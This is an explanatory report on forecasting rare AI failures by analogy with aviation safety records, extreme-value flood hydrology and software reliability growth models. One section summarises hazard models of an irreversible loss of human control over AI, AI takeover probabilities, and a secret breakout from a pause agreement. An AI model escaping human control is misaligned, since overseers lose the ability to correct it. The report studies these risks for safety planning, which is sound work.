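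After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the checklist and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, a fleet of roughly 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Congress made the analysis public a year later. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said the analysts had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds.

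On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX of Ethiopian Airlines crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service at the time. If the estimated 15 crashes were spread evenly over all the flying by the whole future fleet, the chance of one in the 19 weeks between the two accidents was only 1% or 2%. The estimate was probably too low, and the assumption about crews is a likely reason. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, as the checklist required, but they were flying too fast to move it back by hand.

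Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The revised software compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the reading becomes too high.

### Four generations of airliner

Flying has become far safer over the long run despite these new failures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, published in 2026, sorts Western-built jets into four generations by their technology. The last column shows the ten-year average of fatal accidents per million flights for each generation. This is the average for 2025, except for the first two generations, where it is the last average before their traffic fell too low for Airbus to track.

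| Generation | In service from | New technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | Comet, Boeing 707 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | Boeing 727, DC-9 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | Boeing 757, 737 MAX | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | A320, Boeing 787 | 0.04 |

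In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* credits this protection with helping to reduce the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight by 91% compared with the third generation of jets. The fourth generation, which has this protection, had made 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal accident of this kind in the last ten years.

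The averages don't show each generation's early safety record. Airbus reports that safety improved over the life of every generation, but its graphs by generation start only in the tenth year of service. The first point for the fourth generation, in 1997, therefore combines the Strasbourg crash with the rest of the A320's first decade. The data begin in 1958, so they exclude the Comet break-ups. Two break-ups in roughly 9,000 flights is a rate of more than 200 per million flights, about 90 times the first generation's figure in the table.

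Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its own aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights in 2025, while many of the best-known third-generation aircraft are Boeings. Some of its choices about what to count matter as well:

- The 91% compares averages over each generation's whole life. The third generation's average includes the 1980s, when training and regulation were less advanced, so fly-by-wire can't take credit for the entire difference.
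- An accident counts as loss of control only if its main cause was not the failure of a system or component. A crash that began with faulty automation could therefore fall outside the 91%, although this is where new failures from automation would show up.
- The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation because of its technology, although it is newer than most of the fourth. Its crashes do not count against the newest group.
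- The analysis leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. With it, the rate for all jets in 2025 would be 0.11 per million flights instead of 0.09. The change in deaths is much greater, since this crash killed 260 people and the three fatal accidents that Airbus counted killed 83.

Research from outside the industry confirms the overall trend. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra, found that one in 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide ended in death between 1968 and 1977. From 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, the figure was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. These figures are grouped by period rather than by generation of aircraft, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the aircraft themselves. The American figures on ground-proximity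 alarms suggest that some of it came from equipment that airlines could add to older aircraft.

In the equation, each generation brought a ν above zero, but the c's fell by more, and the rates of the new modes also fell over time. A forecaster who extrapolated from propeller aircraft in 1951 would have missed the Comet crashes. Once investigators had explained cabin fatigue, designers and regulators could reduce it like the other known modes, so extrapolating from the Comet in 1954 would have greatly overestimated the danger of jets.

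### The conditions for learning from crashes

This improvement depended on conditions that another technology may not meet. Each crash was a disaster for those on board, but the damage was limited. The largest death toll in these cases was 189, and airlines, regulators and manufacturers survived to change the design. Most recorded AI failures are survivable in this sense, and many, such as an invented legal citation, are trivial by comparison. The catastrophes that most worry risk analysts might not be survivable. If the first failure of some kind could be unrecoverable, a low rate later can't justify a high ν at the start.

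Investigators also found out what had happened. The Royal Navy and others recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft, by weight, from the sea bed. French investigators spent nearly two years on the Strasbourg crash. Both inquiries published their reasoning, including what they could not establish. AI developers are better placed in some ways. They can log every instruction and action, whereas the A320's recorder did not store the autopilot's mode, and they can rerun a model on the same inputs thousands of times at little cost. But outsiders seldom see the logs, and a log of what a model did may not explain why it did it. AI failures often leave no evidence comparable to the fatigue marks around a bolt hole.

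Slow change is the condition that AI most clearly lacks. Fourth-generation jets entered service in 1988, but third-generation jets still made 41% of flights 37 years later. Airlines had received less than a tenth of the planned 737 MAX fleet when the second one crashed, so most passengers who would have flown on the flawed design never did. The Comet fleet took about 20 months to make its first 8,000 flights. An AI service that handles ten million tasks a day completes 8,000 in just over a minute, and its developer can move every user to a new model overnight.

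This speed has some advantages. Common failures show up within hours, and a developer can withdraw a model much faster than an airline can rebuild an aircraft. But when a failure takes months to develop or to notice, the developer might replace the model several times before investigators can explain it, and each replacement could bring its own failure modes.

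## Estimating extremes when the distribution itself moves

A flood wall may have to hold back a flood larger than any measured on its river. Hydrologists estimate the probability of such a flood with extreme value analysis, which infers the upper tail of a distribution from the largest observations. The standard method assumes that the distribution doesn't change over time. Dams, growing cities and climate change violate that assumption, and the ways hydrologists have responded help show whether the method could work for AI failures.

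### From yearly maxima to the 100-year flood

The simplest version of the method keeps only the largest flow in each year. This throws away most of the data, but it allows a useful approximation. Just as the average of many independent draws tends towards a bell curve, the largest of many independent draws from one distribution tends, under fairly general conditions, towards the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

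P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

- M is the largest flow in a year, and x is any level of flow for which the square bracket is positive.
- μ (mu) is the location. Raising it makes every yearly maximum larger by the same amount.
- σ (sigma) is the scale, which sets how widely the maxima spread.
- ξ (xi) is the shape, which sets how heavy the upper tail is. If ξ is negative, floods have a maximum possible size, μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is positive, there is no maximum and the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)).

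An analyst can use this formula without knowing the distribution of ordinary daily flows. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025) explain in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes* that this makes it practical, because weather services often supply only yearly maxima for rainfall. They also warn that real records rarely meet the formula's conditions, because most are short, one day's flow depends on the day before, and several physical processes can produce the extremes.

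The T-year flood is the flow that the yearly maximum has a 1/T chance of exceeding, and T is its return period. For example, the 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. The table shows how the shape affects these floods on an imaginary river with a location of 100 and a scale of 30, both in cubic metres per second.

| Shape ξ | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
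|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 154 | 190 | 212 |
| 0 | 168 | 238 | 307 |
| 0.3 | 196 | 398 | 794 |

The three 10-year floods are fairly close together, but the largest 1,000-year flood is nearly four times the smallest. A 30-year record will contain about three floods of the 10-year size or more, and has a 74% chance of containing none as large as the 100-year flood. The shape, which matters most for the rarest floods, is therefore hard to estimate from a short record.

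For AI, M could be the largest loss from any single failure in a quarter. The earlier example of losses with an infinite average corresponds to ξ = 1, a much heavier tail than any in the table.

### Letting the distribution move

To drop the assumption of stationarity, hydrologists let the location and scale depend on a covariate, z. This is a measured quantity such as the calendar year or the share of a river basin that is built up. A common choice is

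μ_t = a + b × z_t

ln σ_t = c + d × z_t

Here z_t is the value of the covariate in year t, and the analyst estimates a, b, c and d from the data. The logarithm keeps the scale positive. Analysts usually hold the shape constant, because it is hard enough to estimate once. The chance that the largest flow in year t exceeds x is then

p_t = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ_t)/σ_t]^(−1/ξ))

Modest changes in the location and scale have large effects in the tail. On the imaginary river with a shape of zero, the 100-year flood is 238. If the location rises by 15%, the yearly chance of exceeding 238 rises from 1% to 1.6%. If the scale also rises by 15%, so that all floods are 15% larger, the chance reaches 2.8%, almost three times the original.

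### Risk over a period

In a stationary climate, "the 100-year flood" has three equivalent meanings. It has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is 100 years, and one happens per century on average. When the chance changes over time, these meanings no longer agree. Suppose the chance that a river tops a wall is 1% this year and grows by 5% a year, so that it is 1.05% next year. By this year's odds, a flood that tops the wall is a 100-year flood. But the average wait for one is only about 31 years, and the expected number reaches one after about 37 years. By the thirtieth year the chance is 4.1%, which makes it a 24-year flood by that year's odds.

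A clearer approach is to fix a period and calculate the risk over the whole of it:

R = 1 − ∏(1 − p_t)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the years. Each term is the chance of getting through one year without the flood, so the product is the chance of getting through all of them without it. The formula assumes that a flood in one year does not change the chance of one in the next.

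If a flood has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the risk of at least one over 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and grows by 5% a year, the risk is about 49%. In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) propose building this cumulative risk into engineering standards. An engineer would state how long a structure has to last and what risk is acceptable over that time, then work out the water level that meets the target. For a 5% risk over 30 years, the structure would need protection against roughly the 585-year flood, even if the yearly chance of flooding stayed constant.

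The same formula can describe an AI model, with its months in service as the period. But the result depends heavily on how fast the risk grows. If the yearly chance in the example grew by 10% a year instead of 5%, the risk over 30 years would be 82%. Hydrologists have disagreed mainly about whether a short record is enough to estimate that growth rate.

### The hydrology debate

In 2008, seven water and climate scientists wrote in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Hydrologists had long corrected their estimates for dams, drainage and urban growth, whose effects they could study by comparing one river basin with others. Climate change affects every basin at once, so there is no unaffected basin to use for comparison. The seven and other colleagues replied to critics in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015). They argued that floods and droughts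 should change because warming affects snowpacks, evaporation, the intensity of rain and the amount of water that air can hold.

The critics' main objection was that a trend in a short record may be a natural fluctuation. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, 2015) illustrates this with 1,000 values simulated from a stationary process, treating the first 150 as the past. Those 150 values jump upwards at step 70 and fall part of the way back at step 120. Someone who had only this record would probably divide it into three periods with different averages, although the process never changed. Its values depend on one another over long stretches, so they can stay above or below the long-run average for a long time.

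Koutsoyiannis and Montanari therefore set two conditions for calling a process non-stationary. The analyst needs a reason, independent of the data, to expect its probabilities to change in a particular way, and must then test that prediction on data not used to build the model. They accept that rivers change, but advise treating unpredictable change as part of the random variation and accepting a wider range of outcomes. An analyst who mistakes a random swing for a predictable trend will attribute some of the variation to the trend and so understate the uncertainty.

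Estimating a trend also involves a trade-off when the trend is real. *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, 2014) describes how a correct non-stationary model reduces systematic error but makes estimates more variable because it has more parameters. In the imaginary river example, yearly maxima have a standard deviation of about 38 when the shape is zero. Suppose an analyst uses 30 years of independent maxima to predict the average maximum 30 years after the record ends. The standard error is about 7 if the analyst assumes a constant average, but about 37 if the analyst fits a straight line and extends it.

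Now suppose the maxima are rising by 0.5 a year. The constant average will be about 22 too low, but its typical error, counting both sources, is only 23, compared with 37 for the line. The line is more accurate only if the maxima rise by more than about 0.8 a year. An analyst who knew the rate of increase from other evidence could avoid the extra error that comes from estimating it.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, re-examined three American rivers for which others had published non-stationary analyses. They added confidence intervals to the same kinds of estimate and considered how much the results depended on the choice of model. They concluded that when analysts infer the form of the trend from the flood record alone, the extra uncertainty can cancel any practical gain from a non-stationary model, and that a badly chosen form can give physically inconsistent results.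 When the form is uncertain, they recommend keeping a stationary model and allowing for long natural swings.

Milly and colleagues accepted that extra parameters make estimates more variable, but said they had never proposed finding the trend from flood records alone. They wanted to combine records with climate theory, models and expert opinion. They also thought the critics paid too little attention to the opposite error of missing a real trend. The effects of warming may be too small today to distinguish from natural variation but still become important over the decades a dam is in use. They also pointed out that the critics' remedy, accepting more uncertainty about the future than about the past, amounts to a probability distribution that changes over time.

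That last point suggests that some of the dispute is about wording. Both sides wanted to use physical knowledge, and both thought a trend line through a flood record was not enough. They still disagreed about how good a climate projection has to be before an engineer should rely on it. The imaginary river does not settle this, because it shows the typical size of the errors and not their cost. If floods are rising, assuming a constant average always errs towards walls that are too low, and a flooded city may cost much more than a wall that is higher than necessary.

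### What later practice adopted

In a later review, *Nonstationary weather and water extremes*, Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) concluded that non-stationary methods are valuable mainly where there is good reason to suspect a physically plausible and predictable driver of change. They warned that even a 30-year shift may be a temporary departure within a longer record.

Urban growth meets this standard. Rain runs off roofs and roads faster than it runs off fields, and city plans give some idea of how much more land people will build on. Slater and colleagues cite an analysis of 280 American river gauges, finding that yearly maximum floods grow by 3.3% on average for each additional 1% of land that water cannot soak into. A planner who expects another 5% can therefore allow for floods about a sixth larger, even if the local record is too short to show a trend, because the estimate draws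 on many basins, some of which have already been built up.

Official bodies have accepted the problem more readily than any particular solution. Milly and colleagues cite a US executive order of January 2015, which established a federal flood-risk standard, as one of several efforts to account for climate change. The Environment Agency's *Recommendations for future research and practice on non stationarity in UK flooding* called for a practical method that would work on rivers without gauges and reduce the uncertainty of relying on a single site. It also recommended looking beyond yearly peaks to the frequency, duration and clustering of all floods.

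### AI capability as a covariate

AI capability is an obvious candidate for z. One measure is the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own, which Trout and colleagues estimated was doubling roughly every four months. If that trend continued, the logarithm of task length would rise in a straight line, so z would be predictable for a while.

More built-up land makes most floods larger, but the effect of model capability on AI failures is harder to predict. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people will also give it harder tasks with more at stake, and it can do more damage when it goes wrong. These effects could push μ and σ in opposite directions, and their balance could differ between types of failure. The estimated effect of capability on invented legal citations might have the opposite sign from its effect on cyberattacks.

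The record is also very short. There are only 16 quarterly maxima from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, and the non-stationary model has five unknowns (a, b, c, d and ξ). Capability, use, autonomy and press attention all rose during those years, so we could not tell from the data which of them had made the largest losses grow. Severity is also hard to measure, as the poor agreement between MIT's two expert reviewers showed. Shorter blocks would yield more maxima, but each would be the largest of fewer failures, which would weaken the case for using the GEV distribution.

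None of those maxima is a catastrophe, so estimating the risk of one means extrapolating beyond the data. Hydrologists also extrapolate to unseen floods, but they can often use data from rivers that have had larger floods, or from basins that are already urbanized. Nobody can collect data from a world with more capable AI than ours. Extreme value theory has been more useful for forecasting rare behaviours of a single AI model, because researchers can generate many test responses, which they can't do with catastrophes.

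Finally, nobody knows the form of the relationship. Suppose the chance that a model causes a serious accident while in service was 1% for one generation and 2% for the next. By the sixth generation, it will be 6% if it rises by one percentage point per generation, or 32% if it doubles each time. Both patterns fit the two known values, but the risk over generations three to six is 17% in the first case and 50% in the second. The true relationship might also level off, or stay low until models acquire a certain ability and then jump. The equations for μ_t and σ_t can move and stretch one distribution, but a new failure mode adds losses from a different distribution.

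These objections are weaker for common failures. A developer could measure how often each model version invents a citation, fit a curve relating that rate to capability, and test the curve on the next version. That would meet Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's second condition. If the curve kept predicting well, that would be some reason to trust it for one more generation, but the developer still could not use it to estimate the tail of the distribution for catastrophes.

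### Hazard models from late 2026

Some economists take a different approach. Instead of fitting a curve to incidents, they specify how the risk of catastrophe might depend on capability and then choose numbers that match expert judgments. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan of Texas A&M University models an irreversible loss of human control over AI with the formula

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

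- λ(t) is the hazard rate: the chance per month that the catastrophe happens at time t, if it has not happened already. The λ of the earlier formulas was a rate per unit of use.
- F is capability. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- h(F) is the "state hazard", the monthly danger of operating a model of capability F.
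- k(F) is the "step hazard", the danger per unit of capability gained. It represents the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.
- Ḟ is the pace at which capability rises, in units per month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both hazards.

If H is the hazard summed over all the months, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This is the flood formula, 1 − ∏(1 − p_t), with very short intervals instead of years.

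In this model, slower development leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because capability still rises by the same amount. It adds months of state hazard, but it also gives safety researchers more time to increase S. Delay therefore reduces the risk only if the extra knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it.

In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of H = 1.386. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. Three quarters of the total hazard comes after capability passes the halfway mark at 15.1 months.

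Such a path would mislead anyone who extrapolated from experience. In the scenario, there is a 71% chance that the first 15.1 months pass without a catastrophe. An observer who then assumed a constant hazard could use the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the hazard of about 0.2 a month, or a risk of at most 44% over the remaining 2.9 months. The risk in the scenario is 65%, because the hazard grows so fast at the end.

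But this shows only what would happen if the hazard had that form and size. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that half the hazard at full speed is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of the total comes in the second half of the capability range. The calculation uses no incident data, and Gan says the numbers are not estimates.

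Even Gan's "fitted" number for the effect of safety research comes from a judgment, since nobody has measured how much hazard a month of research removes. The AI Futures Project suggested that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan represents this system as a 12-month pause in capability research at the start, and calculates that each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce that reduction. Over 12 months, this reduces H from 1.386 to 0.493. The existing model stays in use during the pause, which adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

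The scenario can still show what a policy would require. Gan considers a limit of 0.0492 on the monthly hazard and a rule that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the limit. At the fitted productivity, closing that gap would take at least 17.2 months even if all computing power went into safety research, and the rule allows 30 months in total. If safety research had less than 0.57 times the fitted productivity (17.2/30), no policy could satisfy both the limit and the rule.

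This threshold does not depend on the 75% figure. Gan mentions lower probabilities, including 25% from one forecasting group for an AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. In the model, a lower probability reduces the hazard and the matching limit in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. If a regulator fixed the limit instead, the ratio of hazard to limit would fall with the hazard, and the threshold would change.

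Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same formula to study a pause agreed between two rival powers. In its main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months before a secret breakout becomes too hard to deter, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The paper labels each input as borrowed, assumed or fitted, and again calls the result a scenario.

Gan's models partly meet the hydrologists' standard. They give reasons, independent of any record, for expecting the hazard to depend on capability, pace and safety knowledge. But those reasons do not determine how large the hazard is or how steeply it rises, and nobody has data on catastrophes to test either. A period without catastrophe would provide some evidence, but most of it would come late. If the total probability of catastrophe were 5% instead of 75%, with the hazard rising in the same way, the first 15.1 months would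 be only 1.4 times as likely to pass safely. The full 18 months would be 3.8 times as likely to pass safely, but by then the period of danger in the model is over.

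## Software reliability growth models and code that keeps changing

Engineers often change software to remove the cause of a failure they have just seen. Since the early 1970s, they have used reliability growth models to forecast failures while these repairs continue. The models are non-stationary by design, because the failure rate in them falls with each repair.

A failure occurs when a program does not do what its user expects, and a fault is the defect that causes it (Lyu, 2002, *Software Reliability Theory*). One fault can cause many failures until someone repairs it. A growth model uses the slowing pace of new failures to estimate how many faults remain.

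### Counting the faults that remain

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 assumes that engineers remove one fault after every failure. While they wait for the next failure, the failure rate is

φ(N − i + 1)

- N is the number of faults in the program at the start.
- i is the number of the next failure, so it is 1 before the first failure and 2 before the second.
- φ (phi) is the rate at which each remaining fault causes failures. It is the same for every fault.

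The term in brackets is the number of faults left. With 100 faults and a φ of 0.02 a day, the program fails twice a day at first and once a day after 50 repairs. An analyst who knew only that 50 repairs had halved the rate could extend this linear decline to zero and infer that the program started with about 100 faults.

The Goel–Okumoto model turns this into a smooth curve. It assumes that failures arrive in proportion to the faults not yet found, which makes the expected number of failures by time t

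m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

- a is the number of faults that testing would eventually find.
- b is the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light.
- t is the time spent testing.

The expected number of faults still in the program is ae^(−bt), and the failure rate is b times that number. Suppose a is 100 and b is 0.02 a day. After 100 days of testing, engineers will have found about 86.5 faults, and about 13.5 will remain. The program will then fail about 0.27 times a day, or roughly once every four days. If nothing else changes, one fault will be left by day 230.

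The estimate of *a* depends on seeing failures slow down, but a fitted curve can show a slowdown that is not in the data. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a related curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM program. The fitted total rose faster and faster over those 14 days. When Huynh extended the curve to 21 days, it began to level off at about day 14.6, just after the data ended. The levelling off came from the shape of the formula, so it was not evidence that the program was running out of faults.

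### When the code changes

Both models assume a finite number of faults, repairs that add no new ones, and an unchanged operational profile. Developers who keep extending a program can violate all three assumptions.

Suppose that on day 100 of the example, a new release adds 40 faults that are as easy to find as the old ones. The program now has 53.5 faults, and its failure rate jumps from 0.27 to 1.07 failures a day. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the first 100 days of data, because the new faults did not exist yet. Testing and repair take 69 days to bring the rate back to 0.27. If a similar release came every 69 days, the rate would keep moving between those two values, and the cumulative number of faults would grow without limit.

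Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, makes this objection about machine-learning services with billions of users. The developers may update the code daily or weekly, adding some faults and removing others, so there is no fixed number of faults to estimate. Yim's statistical test is less persuasive, because it compared the outages with standard probability distributions, not growth curves. Yim then forecast monthly outages directly, without counting faults. Over six years, the average of the previous six months did almost as well as TimesFM, a large forecasting model. This average adapts to gradual change but can't predict a bad release.

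Change-point models let a or b take new values from a certain date. In the example, an analyst could restart the curve on day 100 with an unknown number of faults and estimate that number from later failures. This would not take long, because the program would have about ten failures in the ten days after the release, while the old curve predicts two or three. But the analyst can make this correction only after the failures occur, and it does not predict how many faults the next release will add. To forecast that, the analyst would need a record of how many faults earlier releases had added, and would have to assume that future releases resemble them, which is an assumption of stationarity about releases instead of failures.

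Other models allow for imperfect repairs. If each repair removes its fault with probability p, the Jelinski–Moranda rate becomes φ(N − p(i − 1)). When p is 0.9, 50 repairs leave 55 of the original 100 faults instead of 50. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) describes a version by Mahapatra and Roy in which a repair can also introduce a new fault. If 20% of the 50 repairs did so, 65 faults would remain. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, warn that models that assume instant and perfect repair tend to underestimate both the remaining faults and the failure rate.

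These models still treat a bad repair as one more fault of ordinary size. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to how much a single bad repair can increase the failure rate. For safety-critical software, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only its use since the last repair.

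A change in the operational profile can have the same effect without any change to the code. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch in 1996 because guidance software from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster flight. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it could run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020.

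Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models don't deserve confidence, partly because software doesn't wear out randomly as metal parts do. Littlewood answers that the randomness comes from the inputs. A program may always fail on a certain input, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. This is a good defence of using probability for software that handles varied requests, but a constant failure rate is the wrong model for the leap-year fault, because its trigger arrives on a known date.

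### The limit on what testing can show

Even when every repair works, testing brings diminishing returns, because real faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures and testing tends to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. He also cites a military-style command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After nearly 12 times as much testing, that average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

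The best possible test result is no failures at all, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this would prove. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that it has a constant but unknown failure rate λ. Before the test, the observer considers every value of λ equally plausible. The chance of a failure-free run of t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀), so after the test the observer gives each value of λ a weight in proportion to that chance. High failure rates lose most of their weight, but rates around 1/t₀ or below remain plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

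P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 9%, and for another million, 0.1%.

The target for critical systems in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no other evidence would need to see a program run for a billion hours without a failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion without one. That would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 1,000 copies.

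Starting with every failure rate equally plausible is open to dispute, but an observer who starts with a more favourable view has to rely almost entirely on that view. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, this person must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

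Software can be more reliable than anyone can show before its release. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from operating a large number of them.

An AI service that handles ten million tasks a day could gather such evidence sooner. After 300 days without a certain kind of failure, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure below one in a billion tasks. But this evidence would come from real use, so the public would bear the risk while the developer collected it.

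### Evidence beyond testing

Littlewood and Strigini accept several other kinds of evidence, though they find none of them sufficient for very low failure rates.

If a development method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of missing the target. The calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. The same difficulty limits Bayesian methods that carry evidence over from an old system to its replacement.

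Engineers can also reason from the structure of a system. If two components fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together once in a million. Software teams have tried to get independent failures by writing several versions of a program separately. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

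A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the real world incorrectly, and the proof itself may contain an error. Changing a trusted design in small steps also helps, if engineers leave each version in service long enough to build up its own record. But in some large programs, reliability stops improving after a long history of repairs, because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

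Another solution is to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood describes a complex safety system with a much simpler backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any flaw. If the two are independent, and a flawed backup always fails when the main system does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. No test could show such a low rate directly, but engineers may be able to support each number separately.

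Engineers at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station came close to the limits of testing for its main system. To have 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, they would need about 46,000 demands without a failure. They ran a test of that size, but its demands were not statistically representative of real ones. Experts judged that the evidence as a whole supported a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands, and a review of the plant's safety case found that this was enough.

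### Retraining compared with repair

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that growth models can be adapted to AI by treating retraining as a repair, using the model version as a covariate, and measuring exposure in miles, hours of work or tool calls. They add that evidence is no longer valid once the model, its data sources or its tools change.

The best example comes from self-driving cars in California, where companies had to report how often a test car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. This suggests that analysts can measure reliability growth in an AI system over many months of development, but it doesn't show that they can forecast it. The figures also exclude dangerous behaviour that didn't lead to a handover,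 and easier routes could produce the same decline as better software.

Retraining differs from the repairs that growth models assume. In the earlier equation for new technologies, a change multiplies the rate of each known failure mode by a factor c, and new modes add a rate ν. A perfect repair sets one c to zero, leaves the others at 1 and keeps ν at zero. A programmer who finds the faulty code can often come close to this. Retraining adjusts weights that a model uses for many tasks, so it can change every c and create new failure modes.

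Suppose a model has 50 failure modes, and each causes one failure per million tasks. The developer knows about 20 of them and retrains the model to avoid them, which cuts their rates by 90%. If retraining also makes the 30 unknown modes 50% more common, the total falls only from 50 failures per million to 47. A developer who tested only the known modes would see a 90% improvement. If retraining instead halved the rates of the unknown modes, the total would fall to 17, compared with 30 if the developer had perfectly repaired the 20 known modes and left the others unchanged. The developer can't use a growth curve to predict which of these effects retraining will have.

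Updates sometimes make models worse at particular tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites research on "negative flips", in which a new version improves on average but fails at tasks that the old one could do. It also cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code rather than from worse programming, but software that ran the output directly would still have broken.

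Chishti and colleagues also gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format changed more. The test was small, with three to five runs per prompt. In one case, a model wrote a function that passed every check, but when given the same prompt the next day, it wrote one that failed a check. They suspect a silent update, but randomness in the model's answers could also explain the difference.

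New abilities change the operational profile as well, because people give a better model harder work. Suppose a model fails at one in 1,000 short tasks and 20 in 1,000 long ones, and 5% of its tasks are long. Overall, it fails 1.95 times per 1,000 tasks. Its successor halves both failure rates, but users respond by making 30% of their tasks long, so the overall rate rises to 3.35 per 1,000. A growth curve fitted to the overall rate would have given the wrong direction of change in reliability.

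### A frozen model in changing software

Growth models are more likely to work when the developer keeps the AI model fixed and repairs the software around it. An agent depends on ordinary code that connects it to tools, checks its permissions, stores its notes and retries after errors. Engineers can find and fix faults in this code. In 2025, for example, Anthropic traced a decline in Claude's performance to three bugs, one of which sent up to 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers.

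Suppose an agent does the same amount and mix of work each month, and its developer repairs the surrounding code after each failure. Over five months, it fails 40, 27, 18, 12 and 8 times. Each count is about two thirds of the one before. If the pattern continues, there will be about five failures in the sixth month and about 16 in total from that month on. The developer can compare the forecast with what happens. Littlewood recommends the same approach for ordinary software, with analysts trying several growth models to see which predicts a particular program's failures well, because no model is best in every case.

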